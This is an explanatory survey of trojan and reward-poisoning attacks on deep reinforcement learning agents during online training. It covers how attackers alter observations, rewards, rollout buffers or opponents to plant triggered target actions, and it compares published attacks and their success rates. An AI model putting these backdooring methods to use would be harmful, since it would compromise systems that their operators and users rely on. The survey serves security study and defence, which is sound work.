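# Trojan attacks on deep reinforcement learning policies during online training

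## How a reinforcement learning agent learns from its own experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, gets a number as a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network picks the actions. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) lists self-driving vehicles, warehouse robots and the fine-tuning of language models among its uses.

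A trojan attack tampers with a small share of the agent's training steps so that the trained network behaves normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker appears in its input. These attacks usually feed false inputs to the learning algorithm without changing the algorithm itself, so it helps to know first how the algorithm normally learns.

### States, actions and rewards

At each discrete time step t, the environment is in a state sₜ, the agent picks an action aₜ, and the environment moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ and returns a reward rₜ. The agent's policy, π, is its rule for picking actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. An episode is one run from a starting state to a terminal one, in effect a list of triples (s, a, r).

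The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, write it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R is the reward function.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

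"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Definitions of the decision process vary a little. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, adds a distribution over starting states and leaves γ out of the tuple because the best policy depends on the choice of γ.

The agent often receives an observation, which may leave out parts of the state. An agent that plays an Atari game sees the screen but not the console's memory, and one frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is going. The common fix is to give the network the last four frames together, though a network with its own memory is another option. Castro argues that Atari is for this reason a partially observed problem, even when papers describe it otherwise. This matters for trojans because a trigger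 is normally a change to the observation: the attacker alters the image without changing the game itself. Papers on these attacks still tend to use s, the usual symbol for the state, for whatever the network receives.

### Return, value and advantage

The agent's aim is a high return, which is the discounted sum of rewards from some step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a typical setting, a reward 100 steps away still counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. An action can therefore be a good one even if it brings no immediate reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among practical pitfalls, and an attacker who looked only at the reward of the step being altered would fail for the same reason.

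Three functions describe expected return under a policy π:

- V(s), the value of a state, is the expected return from s onwards if the agent follows π.
- Q(s, a), the action value, is the expected return if the agent takes action a in s and follows π after that.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, measures how much better a is than what the policy does in s on average.

(The letter A does double duty in this literature. In the tuple it is the set of actions, and with arguments after it, it is the advantage.)

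### The policy-gradient update

Let θ stand for the weights of the policy network. After the agent has collected some steps, a policy-gradient method changes the weights like this:

θ ← θ + α Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ|sₜ) · A(sₜ, aₜ)

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number. The term ∇θ log πθ(aₜ|sₜ) is the direction in the space of weights that most increases the log-probability of the action the agent just took. A positive advantage moves the weights in this direction, making the action more likely in that state, while a negative advantage moves them the opposite way, making it less likely. A larger advantage in either direction produces a larger change. The formula uses only the action taken and how well it turned out, without reference to a correct action.

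The older REINFORCE family of methods uses the plain return in place of the advantage. In a state where every action earns a high return, these methods raise the probability of whichever action the agent took, and only the small differences between returns show which actions are better. Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016) explain in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that subtracting an estimate of V from the return leaves the gradient correct on average and makes it much less noisy. Methods that do this are called actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a second network, or a second output of the same network, that learns to predict V by minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual returns.

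In practice the algorithm rarely waits for the episode to end. It plays k steps, adds up their discounted rewards, and uses the critic's estimate for everything after that:

A(sₜ, aₜ) ≈ rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

### A three-step episode

Suppose an episode has three steps, with rewards of 1, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. Working backwards, the last return is 1, the middle one is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the first is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81. If the critic's estimates for the three states, from first to last, are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6, subtracting them from the returns gives advantages of 0.31, −0.3 and 0.4. If somebody changes only the middle reward, from 0 to 1, the first two advantages rise to 1.21 and 0.7, and the third stays the same.

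| Step | Reward | Return | Critic's V | Advantage | Return, middle reward set to 1 | Advantage, middle reward set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.81 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 2.71 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.2 | −0.30 | 1.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The middle action was a slightly bad choice, and an update based on the true reward would make it rarer. With the false reward, its advantage is 0.70, so the update makes it more common. Suppose the agent had two equally likely actions at that step, the network keeps one adjustable score per action (which a softmax turns into probabilities), and α = 0.1. The true reward would lower the action's probability from 0.5 to about 0.493, while the false reward raises it to about 0.517. This change is small, but training consists of a very large number of such updates.

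The advantage of the first step also rose, from 0.31 to 1.21, although nobody altered that step. It rose because the step's return includes the discounted false reward. The agent therefore gets credit for moving to the place where the false reward was.

The critic trains on the same returns, so if the agent kept receiving an extra reward of 1 in the middle state whatever it did there, the critic's estimate would rise to match and the advantage would disappear. The false reward has to depend on the action to have a lasting effect on which action the agent picks.

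### Why an altered step does not stay put

Castro distinguishes online learning, where the agent collects its data by interacting with the environment, from offline learning, where it has only an existing dataset. This report covers attacks on online training.

An image classifier, by comparison, learns from a file of labeled pictures that exists before training starts. An attacker who changes the label on one picture affects the resulting model but not the other pictures in the file.

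An agent in online training generates its own training data, because its current policy decides which states it visits, and those visits become the next batch. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) give an example in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent rates moving left as the best action, most of the training samples will come from the left-hand side, and if it then switches to preferring the right, the samples will shift too. They warn that such feedback loops can leave the network stuck in a poor solution or make it diverge.

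Tampering can spread by more than one route. An altered observation may immediately change the agent's action, and therefore the rest of the episode. An altered reward changes the advantages of that step and earlier ones, which changes the policy at the next update and then the data collected with it.

I think this spread can also hurt the attacker, because it is hard to predict and can damage the agent's ordinary play, which the attacker wants to leave intact. There is also no label to overwrite, since a reward only measures how good the chosen action was. An attacker who controls only observations and rewards therefore has to wait until the agent tries the desired action before rewarding it.

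### How A3C, PPO and DQN use experience

Three algorithms come up again and again as victims.

**A3C** (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of the environment in parallel, 16 in the original Atari experiments. Each copy runs for up to five actions before sending an actor-critic update to a shared network. A3C does not store past experience, so it uses each step in only one update.

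**PPO** (proximal policy optimization) also collects a batch of steps with the current policy, but it goes over that batch several times before replacing it. To make the reuse safe, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) caps the benefit from changing an action's probability by more than a set percentage, such as 20% either way.

**DQN** (deep Q-network) learns Q(s, a), the estimated value of taking action a in state s, by moving each estimate towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). It has no separate policy network and mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value. It stores every step in a replay memory and trains on small random samples from it. In the 2013 version, this memory held the most recent million frames.

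A3C and PPO are on-policy methods, which learn from data that the current policy or a very recent one produced. DQN is off-policy and can learn from old data. This difference affects how long a step altered by an attacker stays in use. According to *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), the standard DQN set-up replays each stored step eight times on average, so DQN learns from a false reward about eight times before newer steps replace it in memory.

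PPO is probably the most relevant of the three today; *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes it as one of the most popular on-policy algorithms. One of the first trojan attacks on deep reinforcement learning, *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019), targeted the A3C family. Kiourti and colleagues used the code for parallel advantage actor-critic, a close relative of A3C introduced in *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clemente, Castejón and Chandra, 2017), although they are often cited as having attacked A3C itself. The difference is likely minor for the attack, since both methods weight their updates by the advantage.

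### Atari games, control tasks and clipped rewards

Most of the evidence on these attacks comes from simulated environments, most often games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Researchers run the games through the Arcade Learning Environment, an interface to a console emulator. The agent chooses from at most 18 joystick and button combinations. In the common set-up, the network receives four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and each action repeats for four frames. A standard training run lasts 200 million frames, or 50 million agent steps, so an attacker who alters one step in a thousand alters 50,000 steps. Kiourti and colleagues used six games, including Breakout and Pong.

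In control tasks built on the MuJoCo physics simulator, the agent moves a jointed body, such as a hopping leg or a two-legged walker. Its observation is usually a short list of joint positions and velocities, and its actions are real numbers rather than button presses. The A3C policy for these tasks outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution and samples the action from it. Some papers instead use grid worlds, which are small boards on which the agent moves from square to square. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the grid has holes to avoid, and the agent observes only the 3 × 3 patch around itself. Rathbun and colleagues also use simulated driving, robot navigation and stock trading.

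Reward clipping, another common practice in Atari training, is directly relevant to reward tampering. Scores differ enormously between games, so Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training and left zeros unchanged. This lets one learning rate work across many games. (PPO's clipping applies to probability ratios, not rewards.) However, as Castro points out, the agent can no longer distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. Clipping can also change which behaviour is best. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) tested agents without clipping and reports that they did worse on some games because unclipped rewards changed the nature of the problem.

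Because rewards are clipped, an attacker's false reward of +1 is as large as any genuine reward the agent gets and does not look out of place. Researchers normally report the game's own score, without clipping or discounting, so published results do not measure exactly what the agent learned to maximise.

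## What a trojan in a policy is, and what it is not

Researchers planted the first trojans in image classifiers, and Yang and colleagues describe two cases from 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a traffic-sign classifier to mistake stop signs with a small sticker on them for speed-limit signs. Chen and colleagues used a pair of sunglasses as the trigger for a face-recognition model, which then identified anyone wearing them as a person the attacker had chosen. Both groups added the trigger to some training pictures and gave those pictures false labels. Both models still worked properly on pictures without the trigger.

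Two groups applied the idea to agents within weeks of each other. In February 2019 Yang and colleagues, at GE Research, presented a grid-world agent that walks to the user's destination, or to the attacker's if a coloured patch appears. They believed this was the first work on trojans in sequential decision-making. In March Kiourti and colleagues claimed the "first training-time Trojan attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents". That claim was too broad, because Yang's group had also trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, with PPO. In the version published at the Design Automation Conference in 2020, Kiourti and colleagues cite the earlier paper and claim only the first such attack on A3C.

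### Three conditions

The 2020 version also has the most useful definition of a trojaned policy. Let π be a normally trained policy and π̃ the trojaned one. E is the clean environment, and Ẽ is the same environment with the trigger in the agent's observations. J(π, E) is the total reward that π can expect in an episode in E. The attacker wants three things to hold:

- Clean return: |J(π, E) − J(π̃, E)| < ε₁. Without the trigger, the trojaned policy does about as well as a normal one.
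- Triggered return: J(π, Ẽ) − J(π̃, Ẽ) is as large as possible. With the trigger, the trojaned policy does much worse than a normal one.
- Control: |J(π, E) − J(π, Ẽ)| < ε₂. The trigger makes little difference to a normal policy.

The tolerances ε₁ and ε₂ are small numbers that Kiourti and colleagues leave open.

Without the clean-return condition, an agent that always plays badly would count as trojaned. No victim would deploy such an agent, so the attack would be pointless. Attackers can produce one by accident. When Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 1 million of 80 million training states in Breakout, the agent failed to learn the game at all.

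Without the triggered-return condition, every normal policy would count, because π̃ = π satisfies the other two for any harmless pattern.

Without the control condition, a pattern that harms every agent could still count as a trigger, as long as it harmed the trojaned agent more. If a grey patch sometimes hid the ball in Breakout, a normal agent would miss some balls too, and part of the trojaned agent's loss would come from the patch rather than from the tampered training. Kiourti and colleagues put their 3 × 3 pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen, where it should not affect play.

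The 2019 version defined triggered return slightly differently, as J(π, E) − J(π̃, Ẽ), which compares a normal policy without the trigger to a trojaned policy with it. Suppose a normal policy scores 400 in the clean game and 250 with the trigger, while the trojaned one scores 400 and 100. The old formula gives a loss of 300, but half of that comes from the trigger's effect on a normal policy. The new formula gives 150. If the control condition holds, the two formulas differ by less than ε₂, so the choice hardly matters.

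Some results from the 2019 version make it possible to check all three conditions at once, at least roughly. Kiourti and colleagues started Breakout agents from a random point in play and counted the states until they lost a life:

| Breakout policy | Mean states until a lost life, no trigger | With the trigger in every state |
|---|---|---|
| Trojaned; attacker could also override actions in training | 660 | 24 |
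| Trojaned; attacker altered only observations and rewards | 621 | 26 |
| Trojaned to act at random | 741 | 20 |
| Normally trained | 613 | 723 |

The trojaned agents survive about as long as the normal agent without the trigger, but their survival time drops sharply when the trigger is present, while the normal agent's does not. The large survival times vary widely (standard deviations of 364 to 549), so the normal agent's apparent improvement with the trigger is probably noise. Survival time is also only a proxy for return.

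Many later papers define success by the action rather than the return. Rathbun and colleagues define an attack's success by how often the policy takes the target action a⁺ in triggered states, and its stealth by how closely the policy's value on the clean task matches a normal policy's. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) keeps both aims and adds that the agent will take the target action "despite any severe consequences". *BehaviorGuard* (2026) more generally describes a shift towards a target behaviour, which may appear as a drop in return or as persistent target actions.

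The action-based definition fits some attackers better. Yang and colleagues' attacker has their own reward function, which the hidden policy maximises, and the user's loss is a side effect. However, Rathbun and colleagues' two objectives leave out the control condition. The natural replacement would be that a normal policy doesn't switch to a⁺ when it sees the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues made this kind of comparison. Their targeted trojans chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time under the trigger, while a normal policy almost always spread its choices over several actions.

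### Why one wrong action is hard to judge

An image classifier handles each picture separately, so a wrong label is already the failure the attacker wanted. A policy's action is wrong only because of its effect on what happens later, and sometimes that effect is small.

Two of Rathbun and colleagues' tasks differ in whether the agent can undo the target action. In the Bitcoin trading task, the target action is to bet everything on a fall in the price, using data from a period when the price boomed. The agent trades daily and can reverse the bet the next day, so it risks only one day's price change. In the highway task, the agent has to merge left to make room for a car entering the road, and the target action is to merge right. At the wrong moment, this causes a collision, which no later action can undo. Rathbun and colleagues suspect that this difference also affects training and explains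 why most attacks worked on the trading task while the older ones did poorly on the highway task.

The same action can be harmless or harmful at different moments in one game. In Breakout, the agent goes through about 20 states between the ball's hits on the paddle. A forced move just after a hit does no harm if the agent can get back in time, but the same move as the ball arrives loses a life.

Whether a trojaned agent counts as failing depends on how failure is defined. In the 2020 results for Crazy Climber, a game about climbing a building, an agent with a targeted trojan survived for an average of 423 states under the trigger, compared with 664 for a normal agent. That difference is small given standard deviations of about 480. But over those states the normal agent gained 13,870 points and the trojaned agent gained none. The trojaned agent stayed alive without climbing, so a tester who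 only counted lost lives could easily have missed the trojan.

Ẽ is also not fully specified, because the formula doesn't fix how long the trigger stays on. When measuring return in 2019, Kiourti and colleagues showed the trigger in nearly every state, whereas Yang and colleagues showed it for a single step. The return of a trojaned policy "with the trigger" therefore depends on when the trigger appears and for how long, a dependence that has no equivalent in a classifier that sees one picture at a time.

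### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a trained network go wrong. The attack exploits a sensitivity that the network developed without anyone tampering with its training. Policies have this weakness too. Kiourti and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which Huang and colleagues used such inputs to make agents fail at their tasks, and Lin and colleagues worked out when the inputs do the most damage.

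Adversarial examples and trojans place different demands on the attacker. Rathbun and colleagues point out that adversarial examples take heavy computation while the agent is running, and that noise made for one observation often fails on the next, so the attacker has to compute it again each time. Many are also so precise that the attacker needs direct access to the agent's sensors. A trojan attacker needs access to training instead, but can afterwards use a fixed pattern, which could be as simple as a sticker. Adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another, but Yang and colleagues note that a trojan trigger should only work on the model that the attacker poisoned.

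The control condition tests this by showing the pattern to a normally trained policy. If that policy misbehaves too, the pattern is an adversarial example, whatever the attacker did during training. In practice, the distinction can be a matter of degree. BadRL, a 2023 attack that Rathbun and colleagues compare with their own, can use the victim network's gradients to optimise the trigger, so the trigger may exploit existing weaknesses as well as the planted behaviour. The 2020 formula for triggered return at least subtracts any loss the same pattern causes in a normal policy.

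### Reward poisoning that makes the agent bad everywhere

Tampering with training doesn't by itself make a trojan either. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) studies an attacker who changes only rewards and wants the agent to learn a policy that performs as badly as possible. The attacker knows neither the learning algorithm nor how the environment works. The method is called an adversarial MDP attack because the agent in effect trains in a Markov decision process (MDP) with the same states and transitions but a different reward function. The attacker has to keep both the number of altered steps and the largest change to any one reward small.

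Changing rewards at random moments achieves little. If all episodes are equally long, it shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Xu and colleagues' two better attacks start from a randomly generated policy π†:

- Action evasion penalises the agent whenever its action is close to the one π† would take. In a maze, some of the penalised turns are likely to be the only way to the exit.
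- Action inducing penalises the agent whenever its action is *not* close to that of π†. The agent learns to wander about at random.

Both attacks alter few training steps because the agent soon learns to avoid the penalised actions, which leaves the attacker little to alter. Xu and colleagues tested them on four classic control tasks and four MuJoCo tasks, with limits on the share of training steps altered that ranged from 0.5% to 20%. Most agents learned much worse policies, but there were exceptions, such as a variant of DQN on a lunar landing task.

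These agents have no trigger, yet they would meet two of the three conditions with almost any harmless pattern as δ. They perform far worse than a normal policy when the pattern is present, and the pattern doesn't harm a normal policy's performance. They fail only the condition on clean return, and the victim would discover that failure in the first test.

Xu and colleagues listed as a limitation that their attacks could not induce a policy of the attacker's choice. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the framework to do this by choosing false rewards that put the target policy as far ahead of the next-best policy as possible. Rathbun and colleagues call such attacks "policy replacement", since the attacker's policy replaces the agent's in every state and the attack leaves the observations unchanged.

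More recent work suggests that the danger varies a lot between tasks. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an attacker to induce a target policy within a budget. Some tasks resist any small-budget attack, even if the learner uses a standard algorithm with no defences. The proof covers linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in a set of known features, and applies to deep reinforcement learning only by approximation.

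Formally, a trojan is also a target policy, defined over a larger set of states. It plays normally in ordinary states and takes a⁺ in triggered ones. The trojan attacker only has to teach the response to the trigger, because the victim's own training teaches normal play.

### Ordinary failure on unfamiliar inputs

Agents also fail without an attacker. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that DQN agents trained on the Atari game Amidar can fail after small, plausible changes to the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that agents still systematically fail when the Atari games they trained on are simplified, whichever algorithm trained them, because they rely on shortcuts.

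A trigger is usually an unfamiliar input, so a bad result on a strange-looking screen doesn't show that an agent has a trojan without a comparison to a normally trained agent on the same screen. This comparison is difficult for the victim because they don't know the trigger, and if they had a trustworthy copy of the agent, they could use that copy instead.

A policy that repeats the same action whenever it sees some pattern is more suspicious than one that just plays badly, but this clue only helps with targeted trojans. Kiourti and colleagues also trained untargeted ones by rewarding random actions in triggered states. In Crazy Climber, the resulting agent did not favour any one action under the trigger, and it would look much like an ordinary agent playing badly.

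### Hard cases

Rathbun and colleagues decided against using a price change as the trigger in the trading task because the target action might then really be the best one, which would make the attack "more of an adversarial example than a backdoor". Such an attack also fails one of the three conditions, depending on whether the price really changed. If it did, and betting on a fall is now correct, the policy doesn't lose money, so triggered return doesn't drop. If only the observation is false, a normal policy may well make the same bet and lose the same money, which violates the control condition.

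Rathbun and colleagues instead gave the agent an extra input that is 1 in triggered states and 0 otherwise. This avoids the problem with prices, but it does not guarantee the control condition. A normally trained agent with the same input would see only 0 during training. Standard gradient updates would therefore leave that input's weights at their random starting values, and the agent's response to a 1 would be unknown until tested.

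Another difficulty is that a trigger may appear by chance in normal play, so that clean return includes some triggered episodes. If this happens in a share q of clean episodes and lowers the return by D each time, clean return falls by about qD. A trigger that ruins one episode in a hundred would lower clean return by 1%, which would be too small to distinguish from the usual variation between training runs. Rathbun and colleagues assume in their proofs that triggered states never occur in the clean task, though they expect the attack to work in practice if such states are rare enough.

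The trigger can even be a legitimate part of the game. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes BackdooRL, a 2021 attack on two-player games in which the trigger is a particular sequence of moves by the opponent. The attacker can set it off without falsifying any observations. The comparison with a normal policy matters even more here, because a sequence of moves that beats every agent is good play rather than a trigger.

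Finally, the policy may switch to the attacker's goal without a trigger. Yang and colleagues trained their agent on a 17 × 17 grid with 30 holes, then tested it on grids with no holes. It always reached the user's destination on grids with sides of 7, 11, 15 and 19 squares. On the 23 × 23 grid, it went to the attacker's destination in all 1,000 trials, although no trigger had appeared. Trials on a grid without holes are identical, so this counts as one failure. A normal agent had no trouble with the same grid. The policy therefore meets the clean-return condition on four of these grids and fails it on the fifth, and whether it counts as a successful trojan depends on which environment the tester takes as E.

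## What the attacker can see and change

The access to training that a trojan attacker needs covers several separate powers, and most attackers would hold only some of them:

- altering observations, for example by adding the trigger
- altering rewards
- altering actions, either before the environment carries them out or in the record afterwards
- reading whole episodes before the agent learns from them
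- querying the task freely, for example to train a second agent on it
- reading the network, including its weights and gradients
- controlling the simulator, and with it what happens after each action
- replacing a component of the training software

An outsourced trainer has all of these. In *PNAct* (2025), the user hires somebody to train a policy or downloads a trained one, then deploys it directly or fine-tunes it first. Yang and colleagues considered similar attackers, either a seller on a model marketplace or a contractor who provides simulation and training as a cloud service. A cloud host that only rents out machines doesn't write the training code, but could in principle read and change whatever is in memory while the code runs.

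A simulator developer can see and change less, because many physics simulators, including MuJoCo, only receive actions and return states, and the victim's own code calculates the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* therefore studies a developer who can neither see nor change rewards. A library maintainer can tamper only with what the library handles, but this may be a lot. For example, the code that stores the agent's experience handles observations, actions and rewards.

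What the attacker knows is separate from what they can change. The attacker in *TooBadRL* (2025) knows the task's states, actions and transitions but not the learning rate, the network's structure or its final weights. *BAFFLE* (2022) considers an attacker who publishes or maintains a dataset for offline learning and has no access to the environment. Online training can't be attacked this way.

### TrojDRL's strong and weak attackers

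Kiourti and colleagues consider two attackers. The strong attacker, who represents an untrusted trainer or cloud platform, can alter observations, actions and rewards. The weak attacker can alter only observations and rewards, for example by hacking the simulator, while the victim trains on a trusted machine and may monitor the process. Neither can change the network's architecture or the learning algorithm.

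By definition, the strong attacker has access to the agent's network, but the attack doesn't use that access and only changes what passes between the agent and the environment. A real outsourced trainer could do much more.

The strong attacker's practical advantage is that they can replace the agent's chosen action with the target action instead of waiting for the agent to try it. In most games this made little difference. With the trigger on screen, Q*bert agents lost a life after an average of 34 states under the strong attack and 35 under the weak one. In Seaquest the averages were 33 and 40. The largest relative gap was in Space Invaders, at 75 and 140 states, compared with 221 for a normal agent. The Space Invaders figures are noisy, with standard deviations above 90 for both attacks, and the weak attacker's agent still gained only 13 points before losing a life, compared with 161 for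 the normal one.

Rathbun and colleagues argue that overriding the agent's actions is unnecessary and easier to detect, and that it produces more conservative policies. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025) add that forcing an action makes the agent try it more often but does not change that action's return.

An outsourced trainer also benefits because the victim never sees the training data. Kiourti and colleagues point out that two existing detection methods need this data, including the altered steps, so a victim who receives only the finished network can't use them.

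### Inner-loop and outer-loop attackers

In 2024, Rathbun and colleagues sorted attackers by when they act. An inner-loop attacker acts during the episode. At each step, the attacker sees the current observation and must decide at once whether to add the trigger. If the trigger is added, the agent acts on the altered observation, and then the attacker sets the reward. Both attackers in TrojDRL work this way.

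An outer-loop attacker lets the agent finish the episode, reads the full list of observations, actions and rewards, and only then picks the steps to alter. The altered list goes into DQN's replay memory or straight into PPO's next update.

In the three-step episode from the first section, the rewards are 1, 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. An inner-loop attacker who alters the middle step has to set its reward before the agent reaches the third. An outer-loop attacker already knows that the third reward was 1, and therefore that the middle action led to a discounted return of 0.9. They can also change the first reward. SleeperNets uses both abilities to set its false rewards.

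The timing also affects what the agent does during training. In an inner-loop attack, the agent takes the target action more often as it learns the trojan, which could cause crashes during training episodes on the highway task. In SleeperNets, the agent picks its action from a clean observation, and the attacker adds the trigger to the record afterward. The 2025 attack by Rathbun and colleagues also changes some of the recorded actions, so the agent learns from actions it did not take.

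A test on the highway task gives some idea of how much the outer loop helps. Rathbun and colleagues switched off the part of their reward rule that depends on what follows the altered step, so that SleeperNets and the weak version of TrojDRL both gave a fixed reward at that step. With 0.5% of steps altered, SleeperNets had an attack success rate near 100% with false rewards of ±20, while TrojDRL reached 57% with ±40. SleeperNets still adjusted the reward of the step before each altered one, which an inner-loop attacker can't do because that step is already over.

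### Does the outer loop need more access?

The 2024 paper claims that an outer-loop attack requires "the same level of adversarial access" as an inner-loop one, and the 2025 paper repeats this. The claim follows from assuming that the attacker has broken into the machine where the agent trains. From there, the attacker can read each observation, action and reward as it passes, and also access the stored episodes.

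An inner-loop attack does not require write access to the victim's stored experience. A hacked simulator that supplies both observations and rewards is enough for TrojDRL's weak attacker. Such a simulator could record a complete episode by logging everything it sends and receives, but an outer-loop attacker must also be able to change steps already in the victim's memory, which a simulator normally cannot do.

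Rathbun, Oprea and Amato have since changed their position. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, written with Wo Wei Lin, they say that outer-loop attacks need "a more pervasive adversary", often one with malware that can reach the training machine's memory. The later view seems right, because the 2024 claim holds for an outsourced trainer or an intruder on the training machine, but not for a simulator developer.

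The learning algorithm also affects what the attacker can see and change. A3C updates its network so often that if an attacker waited for the end of a Breakout episode, the agent would already have learned from almost all of it. PPO's batches can also end in the middle of an episode. An outer-loop attacker could still edit each batch before the update, but would see only part of what followed each action.

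### Checking a comparison of access

Rathbun and colleagues compare their attack with four earlier ones. In plain words, their table comes to this:

| Attack | When the attacker acts | What they alter | What else they need | What they plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperNets | After each episode | Observations, rewards | Nothing | A target action |
| TrojDRL | During the episode | Observations, rewards, optionally actions | Nothing | A target action |
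| BadRL | During the episode | Observations, rewards, optionally actions | Free access to the task | A target action |
| Yang and colleagues' attack | During the episode | Observations, rewards | Free access to the task | A whole policy |
| BackdooRL | While training the agent by imitation | Observations, actions, rewards | Free access to the task, full control of training | A whole policy |

The TrojDRL row is accurate for its targeted attacks, with "optionally" covering the difference between strong and weak attackers.

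The row for Yang and colleagues is more doubtful because it does not list full control of training, even though their attacker runs the whole training loop. Before each episode, the attacker's program chooses between a normal version of the task and one with the trigger, with odds that depend on how well the current policy does in each. When the policy does equally well in both, half of the episodes contain the trigger. The attacker also starts with easy grids and moves to harder ones. An intruder who could alter only observations and rewards would struggle to do this, and a victim watching the training would probably notice.

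The table is meant to list only what each attack strictly needs, so omitting these extras would be fair if the attack also worked without them. Yang and colleagues did not test whether it does. They did place one limit on their attacker, who could not use an architecture designed for several tasks because it might arouse suspicion.

### A trojan in the training software

In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attacks need too much access, and propose two that use shared software and models instead.

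TrojanentRL hides in the rollout buffer, the component that holds the agent's recent steps until the next update. The victim installs a library that contains a malicious version of this buffer. During training, the malicious buffer checks for the trigger, a white pixel in the corner of the image, and tampers with observations and rewards. The victim trains with the same A3C-related algorithm that Kiourti and colleagues attacked, and Vyas and colleagues compare the resulting network to the one TrojDRL's weak attack produces. The attacker no longer has to break into the training machine, but the malicious buffer runs there and handles much the same data as an intruder would.

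Vyas and colleagues argue, without running a retraining experiment, that TrojanentRL survives full retraining. If the victim discards the trojaned weights and trains again with the same library, the buffer poisons the new network too. Their reasoning is sound as long as the victim keeps the compromised library, but replacing the library before retraining would remove the trojan.

In InfrectroRL, the attacker changes some of the weights in a trained network so that a chain of neurons, one in each layer, responds to the trigger and pushes the output towards the target action. This takes minutes on a graphics processor and requires no further training or training data. On clean inputs, the edited network earns the same return as the original would with those neurons removed, so the attack lowers the return only slightly if those neurons contributed little to it. Only InfrectroRL is a post-training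 attack, although *Plan2Cleanse* describes both attacks that way.

InfrectroRL is a borderline case for this report because it involves no rewards, episodes or learning. Retraining from scratch with the same software would remove InfrectroRL but not TrojanentRL.

Vyas and colleagues tested both attacks on six Atari games, alongside their own runs of TrojDRL and BadRL. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, then the benign return ratio, which is the agent's return without the trigger divided by a normal agent's return.

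| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99% / 99% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| Breakout | 27% / 95% | 90% / 95% | 30% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Q*bert | 33% / 78% | 50% / 76% | 31% / 90% | 100% / 85% |
| Space Invaders | 27% / 95% | 100% / 79% | 23% / 98% | 100% / 100% |
| Seaquest | 99% / 76% | 100% / 92% | 97% / 76% | 100% / 87% |
| Beam Rider | 100% / 90% | 100% / 95% | 100% / 91% | 100% / 94% |

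TrojanentRL's success rate is within four percentage points of TrojDRL's in every game, as expected if the two attacks poison training in much the same way.

The TrojDRL figures that Vyas and colleagues report for Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders are oddly low, far below the 99% to 100% that Kiourti and colleagues found. Rathbun and colleagues got 99.8% on Breakout and 98.4% on Q*bert with the weak version of TrojDRL against PPO. The 27% that Vyas and colleagues report for Breakout is close to the 25% that an agent would score by choosing at random among the game's four actions. A difference in set-up may explain the gap, but InfrectroRL's large lead over TrojDRL in these three games probably reflects a poor run of TrojDRL more than a weakness in the published attack.

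### An opponent that loses on purpose

An attacker can also enter training as another player. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) consider a victim who downloads a trained opponent to practise against. The attacker supplies only this opponent, although *Plan2Cleanse* describes the attack as working through "supplied agents or environment components". The opponent sees what any other opponent would see and makes only legal moves.

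The trigger is a short sequence of moves in which the opponent stands still for four steps. If the victim responds with the sequence of moves the attacker wants, the opponent deliberately loses until it has given away a set amount of reward, then plays to win again. The victim therefore receives real rewards from its own environment for the trojaned behaviour, so the attacker doesn't need to falsify any data.

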